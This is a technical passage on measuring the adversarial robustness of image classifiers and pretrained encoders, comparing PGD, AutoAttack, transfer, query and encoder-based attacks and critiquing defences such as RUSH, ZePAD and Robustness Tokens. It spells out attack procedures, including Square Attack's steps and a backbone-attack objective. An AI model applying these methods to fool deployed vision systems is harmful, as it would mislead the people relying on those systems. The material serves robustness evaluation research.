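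Croce and Hein tested 49 models without random components in this way. AutoAttack gave a lower RA than the original paper reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for 8. The exception was a model whose developers had already attacked it with a variant of PGD using 180 restarts of 200 steps. They reported 52.81%, and AutoAttack gave 52.84%. Gradient-based attacks with enough restarts can therefore match AutoAttack on some models, but this one took up to 36,000 gradient steps per image, while AutoAttack needs about 1,900 plus the 5,000 queries.

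### RobustBench's rules and adaptive attacks

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test, so its leaderboard only accepts models on which AutoAttack can be expected to work. A model must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, give the same output each time it receives the same image, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. An adversarially pretrained encoder with a linear head normally meets all three conditions. A nearest-neighbour classifier fails the first, and a classifier that adds random noise to its input fails the second.

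Even for a model that meets these conditions, a fixed set of attacks may miss a weakness peculiar to that model. An adaptive attack is designed after studying how a particular defence works. For example, some defences clean the image before classifying it, using an operation with no usable derivative. Athalye and colleagues run the real cleaning step when computing the classifier's output, but treat it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. Since the cleaned image looks much like the original, the resulting gradient is accurate enough for the attack to succeed.

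AutoAttack cannot choose such an approximation automatically. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimal test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack. RobustBench therefore accepts results from other attacks and lists the lowest known RA, which may be lower than AutoAttack's result.

AutoAttack was still the standard in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Some researchers rely on it to rule out gradient masking. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that masking is unlikely to have inflated its results, because AutoAttack includes Square, which doesn't need gradients. That is a good argument against severe masking, but Square is a fairly weak attack on adversarially trained models. On Mądry's model it leaves an RA of 53.10%, nine points above the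 result for all four attacks combined. If masking disabled the other three attacks on a model like this, AutoAttack would overstate its RA by about nine points.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, uses simpler attacks for its main results because AutoAttack brings nearly all ordinary models below 10%, leaving little to compare. It also cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Detectability matters to someone who plans to screen images for attacks, but it doesn't affect RA, which covers every change within the budget, detectable or not. The dependence on resolution is a reason for caution when comparing results across datasets with different image sizes.

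A result labelled "AutoAttack" may also come from a reduced version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the steps from 100 to 40 to save computation. Its robust accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's for the same models, which is enough to change the ranking of two models with similar scores.

### How far PGD and AutoAttack disagree on pretrained encoders

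Running PGD for more steps can fail to reveal that its result overstates a model's robustness. RoCL's robust accuracy fell only from 40.27% to 39.74% when Kim and colleagues increased PGD from 20 steps to 100. Fan and colleagues trained their own RoCL encoder, added a linear head, and measured a similar 39.54% with 20 steps of PGD, but the same model scored 28.38% under AutoAttack.

Running PGD for more steps only extends the same search with the same loss. Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few iterations of ordinary PGD unless the step size is extremely small, and that such small steps don't give better results either. They conclude that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

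(Addepalli and colleagues give RoCL's AutoAttack result as 23.38%. They say that they took their ResNet-18 results for existing methods from an earlier paper, and RoCL's other five figures agree with Fan and colleagues' table. The 23.38% is therefore almost certainly a copying error for 28.38%.)

The gap depends on the encoder and how the evaluator adapts it to the task. Fan and colleagues ran AutoAttack on all five CIFAR-10 encoders whose PGD results they reported. The table gives the RA under AutoAttack and how many points lower it is than under PGD.

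| Pretraining | AutoAttack, linear probing | Drop from PGD | AutoAttack, adversarial full fine-tuning | Drop from PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 42.22% | 2.2 | 46.19% | 3.7 |
| AP-DPE | 16.07% | 2.2 | 48.13% | 3.4 |
| RoCL | 28.38% | 11.2 | 47.88% | 3.5 |
| ACL | 39.13% | 3.7 | 49.27% | 3.6 |
| AdvCL | 42.57% | 7.9 | 49.77% | 3.0 |

After adversarial full fine-tuning, every model loses between 3.0 and 3.7 points of robust accuracy under stronger attacks, so PGD overstates them all by about the same amount and gives nearly the right order. After linear probing, the drops range from 2.2 to 11.2 points, and AdvCL's lead over the supervised encoder shrinks from 6.1 points to 0.35, which is within sampling error. PGD is therefore least trustworthy after linear probing, which is otherwise the better test of what an encoder learned in pretraining.

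Fan and colleagues checked for masking by varying the budget and the number of PGD steps. AdvCL had higher robust accuracy than the other encoders at every setting. But all these tests used PGD, so they could not reveal harmful changes that PGD tends to miss.

A drop of 3 or 4 points from PGD to AutoAttack is normal. For the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, RA was 0.7 to 4.1 points lower under AutoAttack than under APGD-CE. Addepalli and colleagues treat a larger gap as a sign of gradient masking, because weak attacks fail when the loss changes irregularly around an image. By that standard, of the five encoders, only RoCL and AdvCL with a linear head have suspicious results.

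The gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy can be large enough to reverse a ranking. In Addepalli and colleagues' comparison of ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10, all with linear heads trained on clean images, AdvCL beats supervised TRADES under PGD (50.45% to 49.35%) but loses to it under AutoAttack (42.57% to 47.60%). A reader with only the PGD results would conclude that pretraining without labels had overtaken supervised adversarial training.

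The same thing happens with a larger network, WideResNet-34-10. DeACL leads ProFeAT 57.09% to 54.50% under PGD but trails 48.85% to 51.95% under AutoAttack. Random variation between training runs can't explain the reversal, because the standard deviations over three runs are all below 0.2 points. On CIFAR-100, DeACL again leads under PGD, 32.66% to 31.96%, and trails under AutoAttack, 23.82% to 26.81%.

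Addepalli and colleagues developed ProFeAT, so they benefit from the choice of AutoAttack. It is still the right choice, because the PGD and AutoAttack figures are both upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the lower figure is closer to the true value. AutoAttack also doesn't always put ProFeAT ahead. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, their own run of DeACL leads ProFeAT by 48.15% to 47.02% under AutoAttack, though its lead under PGD was three times as large.

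In recent work, accuracy under PGD can still be much higher than under AutoAttack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a fast form of adversarial training that uses single-step attacks. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the resulting model has an accuracy of 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

GAMA, another gradient-based attack, is a better substitute than PGD when AutoAttack is too slow. Addepalli and colleagues use it for many of their smaller experiments. On CIFAR-100 with the larger network, robust accuracy under GAMA was 25.87% for TRADES, 24.66% for DeACL and 27.41% for ProFeAT, compared with 25.77%, 23.92% and 26.89% under AutoAttack. The three methods rank in the same order under both attacks, and each method's two figures differ by no more than 0.8 points.

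### Attacking a different classifier from the one scored

Even a strong attack gives a misleading result if it targets the wrong classifier. Addepalli and colleagues' nearest-neighbour test reused images made against a linear head, so it was in effect a transfer attack, even though the attacker had full access to the encoder. On CIFAR-100, DeACL's robust accuracy was 24.66% with the linear head and 31.26% with nearest neighbours. Some of the 6.6-point difference may reflect real robustness, but the test can't separate this from the effect of attacking the wrong classifier.

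When they replaced the linear head with a small two-layer network and attacked that network directly, DeACL's RA fell to 22.04%. The nearest-neighbour classifier might do no better under an attack designed for it. An evaluator could build one with Athalye and colleagues' method, using the real vote to compute the prediction and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. The approximation would count a vote from every stored image, weighted by its similarity to the test image, so a small change in the pixels would produce a small change in the result.

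### Attacks on randomised classifiers

Some classifiers use randomness at test time, for instance by adding noise to the image. Each gradient then depends on a single random draw, so successive PGD steps may point in different directions and partly cancel out. Athalye and colleagues solve this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which attacks the average loss over the random draws. At each step, the attacker estimates the gradient of this average loss by averaging the gradients from many draws. With 20 draws, the random variation in the estimate is about 4.5 times smaller than with one.

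Croce and Hein used 20 draws to adapt AutoAttack to randomised defences. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the point where the answer changes that a slightly different draw can make the attack fail. In all nine of their tests on published defences, RA was lower than originally reported, and in seven it was lower by more than 10 points. One defence's RA fell from 52.8% to 26.3%.

The threat model should also specify how many attempts the attacker has. If a randomised classifier labels an attacked image correctly 90% of the time, an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

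Kim and colleagues tested a randomised version of RoCL, which makes many random crops and colour variations of an image and averages their features before classifying it. Averaging slightly raised both SA, to 84.11%, and accuracy against adversarial images made on another model, to 66.86%. Under an EOT attack, the randomised version's RA was 33.24%, about seven points below plain RoCL's 40.27% under PGD. Because the attacks differ, this gap doesn't prove that averaging made RoCL less robust, but it is no evidence that averaging helped.

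The highest RA in Qi and Shah's 2022 survey also belongs to a randomised classifier, *RUSH* (Pang, Liu and Zhou, 2022). The survey gives it an SA of 87.9% on CIFAR-10 and an RA of 79.5%, higher than that of RobustBench's current leader. RUSH doesn't use adversarial training. Pang, Liu and Zhou pretrained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR, adding random noise of up to 0.3 to the pixel values of one of the two views, and then trained a linear head on noisy images. To classify an image, RUSH makes 64 noisy copies and takes a vote. The noise can be nearly ten times as large as the attacker's budget of 8/255.

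To account for the randomness, Pang and colleagues averaged over 64 noisy copies when computing gradients for the attacks. They ran both 20-step PGD and standard AutoAttack at 8/255, and RUSH scored 77.8% under PGD and 79.5% under AutoAttack. The survey uses the AutoAttack result for RUSH but PGD results for RoCL and ACL. This would normally put RUSH at a disadvantage, but its AutoAttack score was higher than its PGD score.

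AutoAttack contains two improved versions of PGD and should not be weaker than the ordinary one, so this is a reason for doubt. RUSH also shows two of the warning signs. Its RA rises with the number of PGD steps, from 77.5% at 20 to 78.0% at 40 and 78.3% at 80. More seriously, a black-box attack lowers its accuracy more than a white-box one does. In an experiment by Pang and colleagues, adversarial images made on an ACL model lowered RUSH's accuracy to 62.3%, while images made on RUSH itself lowered it only to 79.9%.

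All of these images were within the budget, so RUSH's true RA is at most about 62.3%. It is probably well below that, since images made to fool a different network are rarely the most harmful ones for this network. The attack code seems sound, because it gave ordinary results for ACL (52.8% under PGD and 49.3% under AutoAttack). One possible explanation is that, with so much noise, 64 copies are too few for a reliable gradient. Pang and colleagues varied the number of copies from 1 to 128, but they changed it in the attack and the vote together, so a stronger attack and a stronger defence could have offset each other. One way to test this explanation would be to keep the vote at 64 copies and raise the number in the attack until RA stops falling.

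## Measuring robust accuracy with black-box attacks

A black-box attacker, who cannot access the model's gradients, has two common ways to find adversarial images. A transfer attack creates them using a different model, while a query attack finds them by trial and error, using the target model's outputs.

### Transfer attacks

In a transfer attack, the evaluator picks a source model that does the same task, runs PGD on it within the budget, and scores the target on the resulting images.

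The images do more damage when the two models share more weaknesses. For the earlier linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 1), a white-box attacker with a budget of 0.1 could lower the score from 0.3 to −0.1 and flip the prediction. An attacker whose source model has weights (1, 2, 1) would lower all three inputs, which reduces the target's score only to 0.1 and leaves the prediction correct. A source with weights (5, −3, 0.5) would lower the score to −0.1, as the white-box attack does, because its weights have the same signs as the target's.

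A source model that is dissimilar to the target therefore inflates the measured RA. So does a weak source, on which PGD finds few harmful changes that could transfer. The inflation can be large even when the models have a lot in common. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked ResNet-18 encoders that had all been pretrained on CIFAR-10, but with different methods. The attack aimed to push every image into one chosen class. Against an encoder pretrained with VIbCReg, adversarial images made on a MoCo v2+ encoder succeeded 68.1% of the time, while those made on a SwAV encoder succeeded 3.6% of the time.

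How a source model was trained seems to matter more than its architecture. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) sorted public models into four groups: ordinary training, adversarial training in ℓ∞, adversarial training in ℓ2, and training for resistance to image corruptions such as blur. This grouping made the largest difference when they chose source models to train a defence against. Their defence, also called PubDef, trains on adversarial images generated using one model from each group.

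They then tested PubDef with 24 public source models and 11 attack methods, and reported its lowest accuracy across the 264 combinations. On CIFAR-10, PubDef scored 88.6%, with an SA of 96.1%. The best adversarially trained model of the same architecture that they found on RobustBench scored 68.8% in this test, with an SA of 85.3%. PubDef's 88.6% is well above the 75.28% of RobustBench's current leader, but PubDef faced a much more limited attacker, which could use only public models and could not train a new one or query the target repeatedly.

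A transfer result is hard to interpret unless the evaluator names the source model, its training procedure, the attack and the budget. If there are several source models, the evaluator should also say whether the figure is the average accuracy across them, the lowest accuracy against any one of them, or the share of images classified correctly against all of them. This share is the lowest of the three because attacks from different source models can cause errors on different images.

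### Query attacks and Square Attack

A query attack needs no source model. The attacker changes the image a little, submits it to the target, and keeps the change if the target has become less sure of the correct class. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed the version that AutoAttack includes. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, it goes through these steps:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within each stripe, raise or lower each of the three colours by the full ε, at random.
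2. Query the target and compute the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the wrong ones. A margin below zero means that the attack has succeeded.
3. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, change every value inside the square to ε above the original or to ε below it, again at random.
4. Query the target again. Keep the new square if the margin has fallen, and otherwise undo it.
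5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, with smaller squares as the attack goes on, until the margin is below zero or the queries run out.

If the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class 3, the margin is 2. A square that changes these scores to 4.6 and 3.1 lowers the margin to 1.5, so it stays. (As in PGD, all pixel values stay between 0 and 1.)

For ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues start with squares that cover 5% of the picture, which would be 7 × 7 pixels on a CIFAR-10 picture. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack halves this share after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 queries and four more times after that. On a CIFAR-10 picture, it would therefore change single pixels from query 2,000 onwards. Shrinking the squares serves the same purpose as shrinking the step size in PGD.

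The shape matters because convolutional networks process an image through small square filters, and a square fully covers more of these filters than any other shape of the same area. Square Attack needed 73 queries on average against an ordinary ImageNet model. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the same number of changed pixels over the image, each with its own random sign, the attack needed an average of 401.

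These averages count only the images on which the attack succeeded, so they should be reported with the query limit and the failure rate. The limit can greatly affect results on robust models. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using 50 restarts of up to 20,000 queries each. That allowed up to a million queries per image, compared with 5,000 in AutoAttack. The attack lowered the model's RA to 88.25%, close to the 88.13% reached by the best white-box attack at the time.

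The evaluator should also state what the target returns. Square Attack needs a score for every class, so it can't be used on a service that returns only the predicted label. Some other query attacks need only the label.

### RoCL's results against transferred images

Kim and colleagues ran transfer attacks between three ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10, one trained with RoCL, one with TRADES and one with ordinary adversarial training (AT). The table gives accuracies at a perturbation size of 8/255. It lists RoCL twice as a source because two kinds of attack were run on it. The PGD attack went through a linear head and tried to change the predicted class. The instance-wise attack went through the projector and tried to make RoCL mistake one picture for another, as in RoCL's own training.

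| Target | SA | White-box PGD | AT images | TRADES images | RoCL images (PGD) | RoCL images (instance-wise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 81.63% | 44.50% | – | 77.48% | 69.83% | 47.25% |
| TRADES | 77.03% | 48.01% | 60.73% | – | 64.81% | 46.22% |
| RoCL | 83.71% | 40.27% | 66.76% | 77.33% | – | – |

RoCL's accuracy is 66.76% on adversarial images made using the AT model and 77.33% on those made using the TRADES model, but only 40.27% under white-box PGD. All three figures are upper bounds on the same true RA, so the two higher ones don't tighten the bound from white-box PGD. Taking 77.33% as RoCL's RA would overestimate it by at least 37 points.

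TRADES is a weak source of adversarial images here. At 8/255, its images lower the AT model's accuracy by about 4 points and RoCL's by about 6, while images from the AT model lower RoCL's by 17. Doubling the perturbation budget to 16/255 lowers RoCL's accuracy on the TRADES images to 62.98%, slightly below its accuracy on the AT images at 8/255.

Using both sources would not close the gap. If the TRADES and AT images caused errors on entirely different pictures, RoCL would still classify about 60% correctly under both attacks. If the AT images caused errors on every picture that the TRADES images did, the figure would be 66.76%.

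Kim and colleagues call RoCL superior to TRADES against adversarial images generated with the AT model, with accuracies of 66.76% and 60.73%. RoCL leads because its standard accuracy is 6.7 points higher. The attack lowers each model's accuracy by between 16 and 17 points. Under white-box PGD, TRADES leads by 7.7 points.

### When a black-box attack beats a white-box one

If a black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one, the white-box attack was not at full strength, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues found this when they tested the same MNIST model, which had been trained against ℓ∞ attacks, with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5. RA under PGD was 69.2% with one start, 51.3% with ten and 36.0% with a hundred, but a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

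But high accuracy under a black-box attack doesn't show that PGD is working well. Another query attack, SignHunter, left the same model at 94.9% accuracy, and an evaluator who checked PGD only with SignHunter would have wrongly concluded that PGD was working well.

Kim and colleagues' table seems to contain a milder case. TRADES scores 48.01% under white-box PGD but 46.22% on RoCL's instance-wise images. Taken at face value, these scores mean PGD missed some harmful changes. A shortfall of 1.8 points would not be unusual, since AutoAttack often lowers PGD's figure by more.

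Doubling the budget to 16/255 has strangely little effect on accuracy on the instance-wise images. TRADES drops only from 46.22% to 45.73%, and the AT model rises slightly, from 47.25% to 47.42%. For every other pair of source and target, accuracy falls by 14 to 25 points, and white-box PGD at 16/255 brings TRADES down to 22.55%. If the perturbations were causing most of the mistakes on the instance-wise images, larger perturbations should cause more of them.

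One explanation is that these images started from augmented views instead of the original pictures, though this is an inference because Kim and colleagues don't say how they prepared the test images. In training, RoCL perturbs a view that may show as little as 8% of the picture's area, often with altered colours. If the test images were made the same way, the two targets had to classify crops of a kind they had probably not trained on, and their accuracy could have dropped to about 47% before any perturbation. The images would also lie far outside the budget around the original pictures, so comparing the result with white-box PGD would make no sense.

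Two other explanations are possible. The instance-wise attack may have kept its training settings of seven steps of 0.007, which can move a pixel value by at most 0.049, less than the larger budget of 0.063. But it could still make changes about one and a half times as large as under the smaller budget, so accuracy should have fallen somewhat. Alternatively, both columns may report the same budget by mistake, with the small differences due to random variation between runs.

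Scoring the two targets on unperturbed views would test the first explanation. If they already score about 47%, the perturbations had almost no effect. Until someone checks this, the 46.22% is poor evidence that white-box PGD was too weak against TRADES.

### Attackers who have the public encoder

Pretrained encoders create a threat model between white-box and black-box, in which an attacker can download the public encoder but can't see the user's head or fine-tuned weights. In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) assume that the attacker doesn't know the user's task either. Their attack, AdvEncoder, uses the encoder to construct a single perturbation or patch that works on many different images and misleads any classifier built on that encoder.

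An attacker can also run PGD on the encoder without any head. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, call this a backbone attack. It maximises

1 − cos( h(x + δ), h(x) )

which pushes h(x + δ), the features of the altered image, as far as possible from their original direction, in the hope that any head will then misread them. It should begin from a random point, because at δ = 0 the similarity is already at its maximum and the gradient is zero.

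To test such attacks, Arakelyan and colleagues trained 352 classifiers on 21 public encoders, using four datasets and four fine-tuning methods, and compared about 20,000 source-target pairs. The backbone attack was more effective than a strong query attack and often nearly as effective as a white-box one. Knowing the encoder's weights helped the attacker about as much as knowing everything else about how the user had built the classifier. All 21 encoders had ordinary pretraining, so the study doesn't show how well these attacks work against adversarially pretrained ones.

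Fine-tuning the encoder gives little protection by itself. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned six public encoders on STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and then attacked the resulting models with images made from the public versions. Five of the models assigned over 99% of the images, on average, to the attacker's chosen class, and the sixth assigned 84%. Lei and colleagues suggest that the encoder's weights hardly change during fine-tuning, which would make the public version an excellent source model.

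An attacker who has only the public encoder can't do more damage than one who has the whole classifier, so a classifier's accuracy in this setting is at least its true white-box RA. But high accuracy in this setting doesn't guarantee high white-box RA, which is a problem for two recent defences.

### ZePAD

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) presents ZePAD, which combines three encoders, each with its own head. Two are public encoders, pretrained by different methods, that the user fine-tunes on adversarial images. The user trains the third privately, on clean images only. The idea is that an attack made on one public encoder will fool the other two less often.

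ZePAD averages the three sets of class probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident heads. If m is the highest probability that a head assigns to any class, its weight is proportional to

m · e^{3(m − 0.5)}

If the three heads' highest probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, the first head gets 75% of the weight and the others get 12.5% each. Lei, Yang and Zhang expect the private encoder to be the most confident on clean images and the fine-tuned encoders to be the most confident on attacked images.

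The ZePAD experiments used the AdvEncoder attack at 10/255 on eleven public encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10. When CIFAR-10 was also the final task, the public encoders alone averaged 93.34% SA and 22.41% RA, while ZePAD averaged 93.57% and 78.27%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, ZePAD raised average SA from 66.41% to 94.59% and RA from 13.11% to 86.97%. Much of this SA gain probably comes from training on house numbers, which the public encoders had never seen. When the adversarial fine-tuning used CIFAR-10 instead, SA on SVHN was 77.12% and RA was 59.47%.

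A large part of the robustness comes from having encoders that the attacker didn't target. In one experiment on animal photographs, the public encoder alone had a robust accuracy of 35.46%. Adding the other two encoders, without adversarial fine-tuning, raised it to 59.40%. Adversarial fine-tuning then raised it to 74.71%.

AdvEncoder is also a weak attack on models with adversarial training. When Lei, Yang and Zhang fine-tuned a SimCLR encoder with TRADES, AdvEncoder lowered its accuracy on STL10 only from 50.79% to 50.66%. With a MoCo v2+ encoder, accuracy was higher under attack (52.28%) than without it (50.50%). White-box PGD, with a smaller budget, lowered the accuracy of Kim and colleagues' TRADES model on CIFAR-10 by 29 points.

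Lei, Yang and Zhang also report what they call a white-box test, in which the attacker has both public encoders. The attacker still lacks the private encoder and the heads, and the attacks don't go through the combined system. Average RA on CIFAR-10 was 80.05%, slightly higher than the 78.27% against the less informed attacker, and it was also higher on three of the other five datasets. The two tests used different pairs of encoders, which may explain the higher RA, but these results hardly suggest that the attacker made good use of the extra knowledge. On ImageNet20, a 20-class subset of ImageNet, average RA was lower, at 52.35% against 62.48%, and one pair of encoders fell to 30.75%.

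The ZePAD paper doesn't report a test against an attacker who knows the whole defence, so ZePAD's white-box RA is unknown. Such an attacker could run PGD through all three encoders, their heads and the weighting formula at once. Nothing in the design should prevent this, because the formula has usable gradients and the system contains no randomness.

### Robustness Tokens

*Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) presents a method for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence of vectors called tokens. The user appends ten secret tokens, the same for every image, to the public encoder's input and trains only these, leaving the encoder's weights unchanged.

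The training maximises the sum of two cosine similarities. The first compares the features of a clean image with and without the extra tokens, so that the encoder stays useful for ordinary tasks. The second compares the features of an attacked image with the tokens to those of the clean image without them, so that the tokens learn to undo the attack. Training takes about 200 steps of eight images each, far less than adversarial training of a whole encoder requires.

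Pulfer and colleagues tested the tokens mainly on DINOv2, a widely used family of encoders without adversarial pretraining. They trained linear heads on ImageNet and attacked with PGD and AutoAttack. The table gives results for three encoder sizes.

| Encoder | SA, original | SA, with tokens | PGD, original | PGD, with tokens | AutoAttack, original | AutoAttack, with tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
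| Small | 80.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% | 31.9% | 0.5% | 29.5% |
| Base | 83.4% | 83.1% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.9% | 46.4% |
| Large | 85.5% | 84.2% | 0.3% | 62.9% | 1.8% | 60.1% |

Pulfer and colleagues call their attacks white-box because the attacker knows the encoder's architecture and weights. But the attacker doesn't know the tokens and makes every adversarial image on the model without them. For the model with tokens, these are transfer attacks from a very similar source model. The 60.1% under AutoAttack is therefore not comparable with RobustBench results, where AutoAttack runs directly on the model being evaluated.

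The PGD attacks also made smaller changes than their stated budget of 8/255 suggests, because Pulfer and colleagues required a peak signal-to-noise ratio of at least 40 decibels between the clean and attacked images. That limits the root-mean-square change to 1% of the pixel range, or about 2.5/255. An attack that changed every value by the full 8/255 would have a ratio of about 30 decibels.

They did not test the tokens against an attacker who knows about them. They acknowledge that, because training is so quick, an attacker might train a similar set and use it to strengthen the attack, though the user could vary the number of tokens and the layers they appear in. An attacker could respond by training many sets and attacking the average loss over all of them, as expectation over transformation does for random defences. If the user's tokens leaked, the attacker could run PGD with them in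 place. That test would give the white-box RA and show how much of the 60.1% depends on keeping the tokens secret.

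## Why the two accuracies are reported together

A poor classifier can score well on one of the two accuracies, so an evaluator who has measured RA with a suitable attack still has to report SA too. In Kim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, SimCLR has an SA of 91.25%, higher than both RoCL and supervised adversarial training. Anyone who saw only SA would choose SimCLR, although its RA under PGD is 0.63%.

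RA alone can also mislead. A classifier that answers "frog" for every image is right on 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set, because the ten classes are equally common. No attacker can change its answer, so its RA is also 10%. That is sixteen times SimCLR's RA, even though the classifier is useless.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, construct a case in which a constant answer has the best RA of all. Their inputs are points on a line, which they divide into intervals of length ε, with the correct label alternating from each interval to the next. A classifier that knows every label has an SA of 100% and an RA of 0%, because an attacker who can move a point by ε can always push it into a neighbouring interval. A classifier that always answers "positive" scores 50% on both. (The example is artificial in one respect. The attacker's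 move also changes which label is correct, and image budgets are meant to be too small for that.)

A high robust accuracy (RA) guarantees a standard accuracy (SA) at least as high, but the SA can be much higher. Kim and colleagues' TRADES model has an RA of 48.01% and an SA of 77.03%. Their RoCL encoder, fine-tuned adversarially with an added self-supervised loss, has a similar RA of 49.66% but an SA of 91.34%.

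### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang and colleagues divide a model's failures under attack into natural error and boundary error. Natural error is the share of images that the model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right, but that lie so close to a point where its answer changes that an allowed perturbation can push them across. Together they make up the robust error:

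robust error = natural error + boundary error

1 − RA = (1 − SA) + (SA − RA)

Boundary error is therefore SA minus RA. Zhang and colleagues work with two classes, but robust error is the sum of natural error and boundary error for any number of classes, because an image misclassified under attack was either already misclassified or became so because of the attack. In the earlier example of ten images, a natural error of 20% and a boundary error of 30% add up to a robust error of 50%.

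The table applies this to Kim and colleagues' ResNet-18 results at 8/255, with the constant classifier added.

| Model | SA | RA | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | 10.00% | 10.00% | 90.00% | 0.00% |
| SimCLR | 91.25% | 0.63% | 8.75% | 90.62% |
| RoCL | 83.71% | 40.27% | 16.29% | 43.44% |
| Supervised adversarial training | 81.63% | 44.50% | 18.37% | 37.13% |
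| TRADES | 77.03% | 48.01% | 22.97% | 29.02% |

From SimCLR down to TRADES, natural error rises at every step and boundary error falls by more. Supervised adversarial training, for instance, has 2.08 points more natural error than RoCL and 6.31 points less boundary error, which gives it an RA 4.23 points higher. Boundary error is still the larger part for all four trained models, so most of their failures under attack are on images that they classify correctly when nobody interferes. (TRADES, whose loss comes from Zhang and colleagues' paper, penalises a stand-in for each kind of error.)

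A weak attack understates boundary error, the gap between SA and RA. SA doesn't depend on the attack, but if the attack fails to find a change that would cause a correctly classified image to be misclassified, that image counts toward RA instead of boundary error. For Fan and colleagues' RoCL encoder with a linear head, boundary error is 40.36% under PGD and 51.52% under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack.

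A single-step attack can overestimate robustness by enough to make the less robust of two models look more robust. In *On Adversarial Robustness*, Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) compared hand-designed networks with networks found by automatic search, all without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, DARTS, found by search, had an SA of 97.03%, against 93.48% for a hand-designed ResNet-18. Under Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step attack at 8/255, DARTS also had the smaller boundary error, 38.50% against 41.05%. Under ten steps of PGD, the boundary error rose to 89.94% for DARTS and 69.21% for the ResNet-18. Carlini and colleagues advise against ever using the single-step attack alone in an evaluation.

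### Comparing two pairs of accuracies

If one model has both higher SA and higher RA than another, it is the better choice under that threat model, with no need to weigh one accuracy against the other. No trained model in the table beats another on both, and SimCLR doesn't even beat the constant classifier on both.

Which encoder is more robust can also depend on the attack. After adversarial full fine-tuning, Fan and colleagues' AdvCL encoder has higher standard accuracy than ACL, and it has higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack but not under PGD.

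To rank the remaining pairs, researchers combine the two accuracies into a single score. A weighted sum has the clearest meaning. If attackers alter a share q of the inputs and leave the rest alone, then

expected accuracy = (1 − q) · SA + q · RA = SA − q · (SA − RA)

The model's expected accuracy is its SA minus a fraction q of its boundary error. The next table gives this expected accuracy for three values of q, followed by two other common scores, the harmonic mean of SA and RA and the ratio RA/SA. At q = 50%, the expected accuracy is the plain average of SA and RA, which ranks models in the same order as their sum.

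| Model | 5% attacked | 20% attacked | 50% attacked | Harmonic mean | RA/SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 100.0% |
| SimCLR | 86.7% | 73.1% | 45.9% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| RoCL | 81.5% | 75.0% | 62.0% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Supervised adversarial training | 79.8% | 74.2% | 63.1% | 57.6% | 54.5% |
| TRADES | 75.6% | 71.2% | 62.5% | 59.2% | 62.3% |

Every column has a different winner, and in the last column it is the classifier that always says "frog".

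#### The weighted sum

The choice between SimCLR, RoCL and supervised adversarial training depends on how often the user expects attacks. RoCL becomes more accurate overall than SimCLR when q, the share of images that attackers alter, reaches about 16%. This threshold is the difference in standard accuracy (7.54 points) divided by the difference in boundary error (47.18 points). Supervised adversarial training overtakes RoCL at about 33%. For a user who expects attackers to alter one image in twenty, SimCLR is the best of the three, even though almost every attack on it will succeed.

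That advice assumes that all mistakes matter equally. Carlini and colleagues point out that a mistake on an attacked input may matter more or less than one on an ordinary input, depending on the application. They say any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are very unlikely and the resulting errors do little harm. If a mistake on an attacked image instead matters ten times as much as one on an ordinary image, RoCL overtakes SimCLR when 1.9% of images are attacked, rather than 16%, and supervised adversarial training overtakes RoCL at 4.7% rather than 33%.

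A harder problem is that q may depend on the model. Attackers who find that nearly all their attempts work have a reason to make more, so if a user installs SimCLR assuming that q is 5%, q may soon rise above that.

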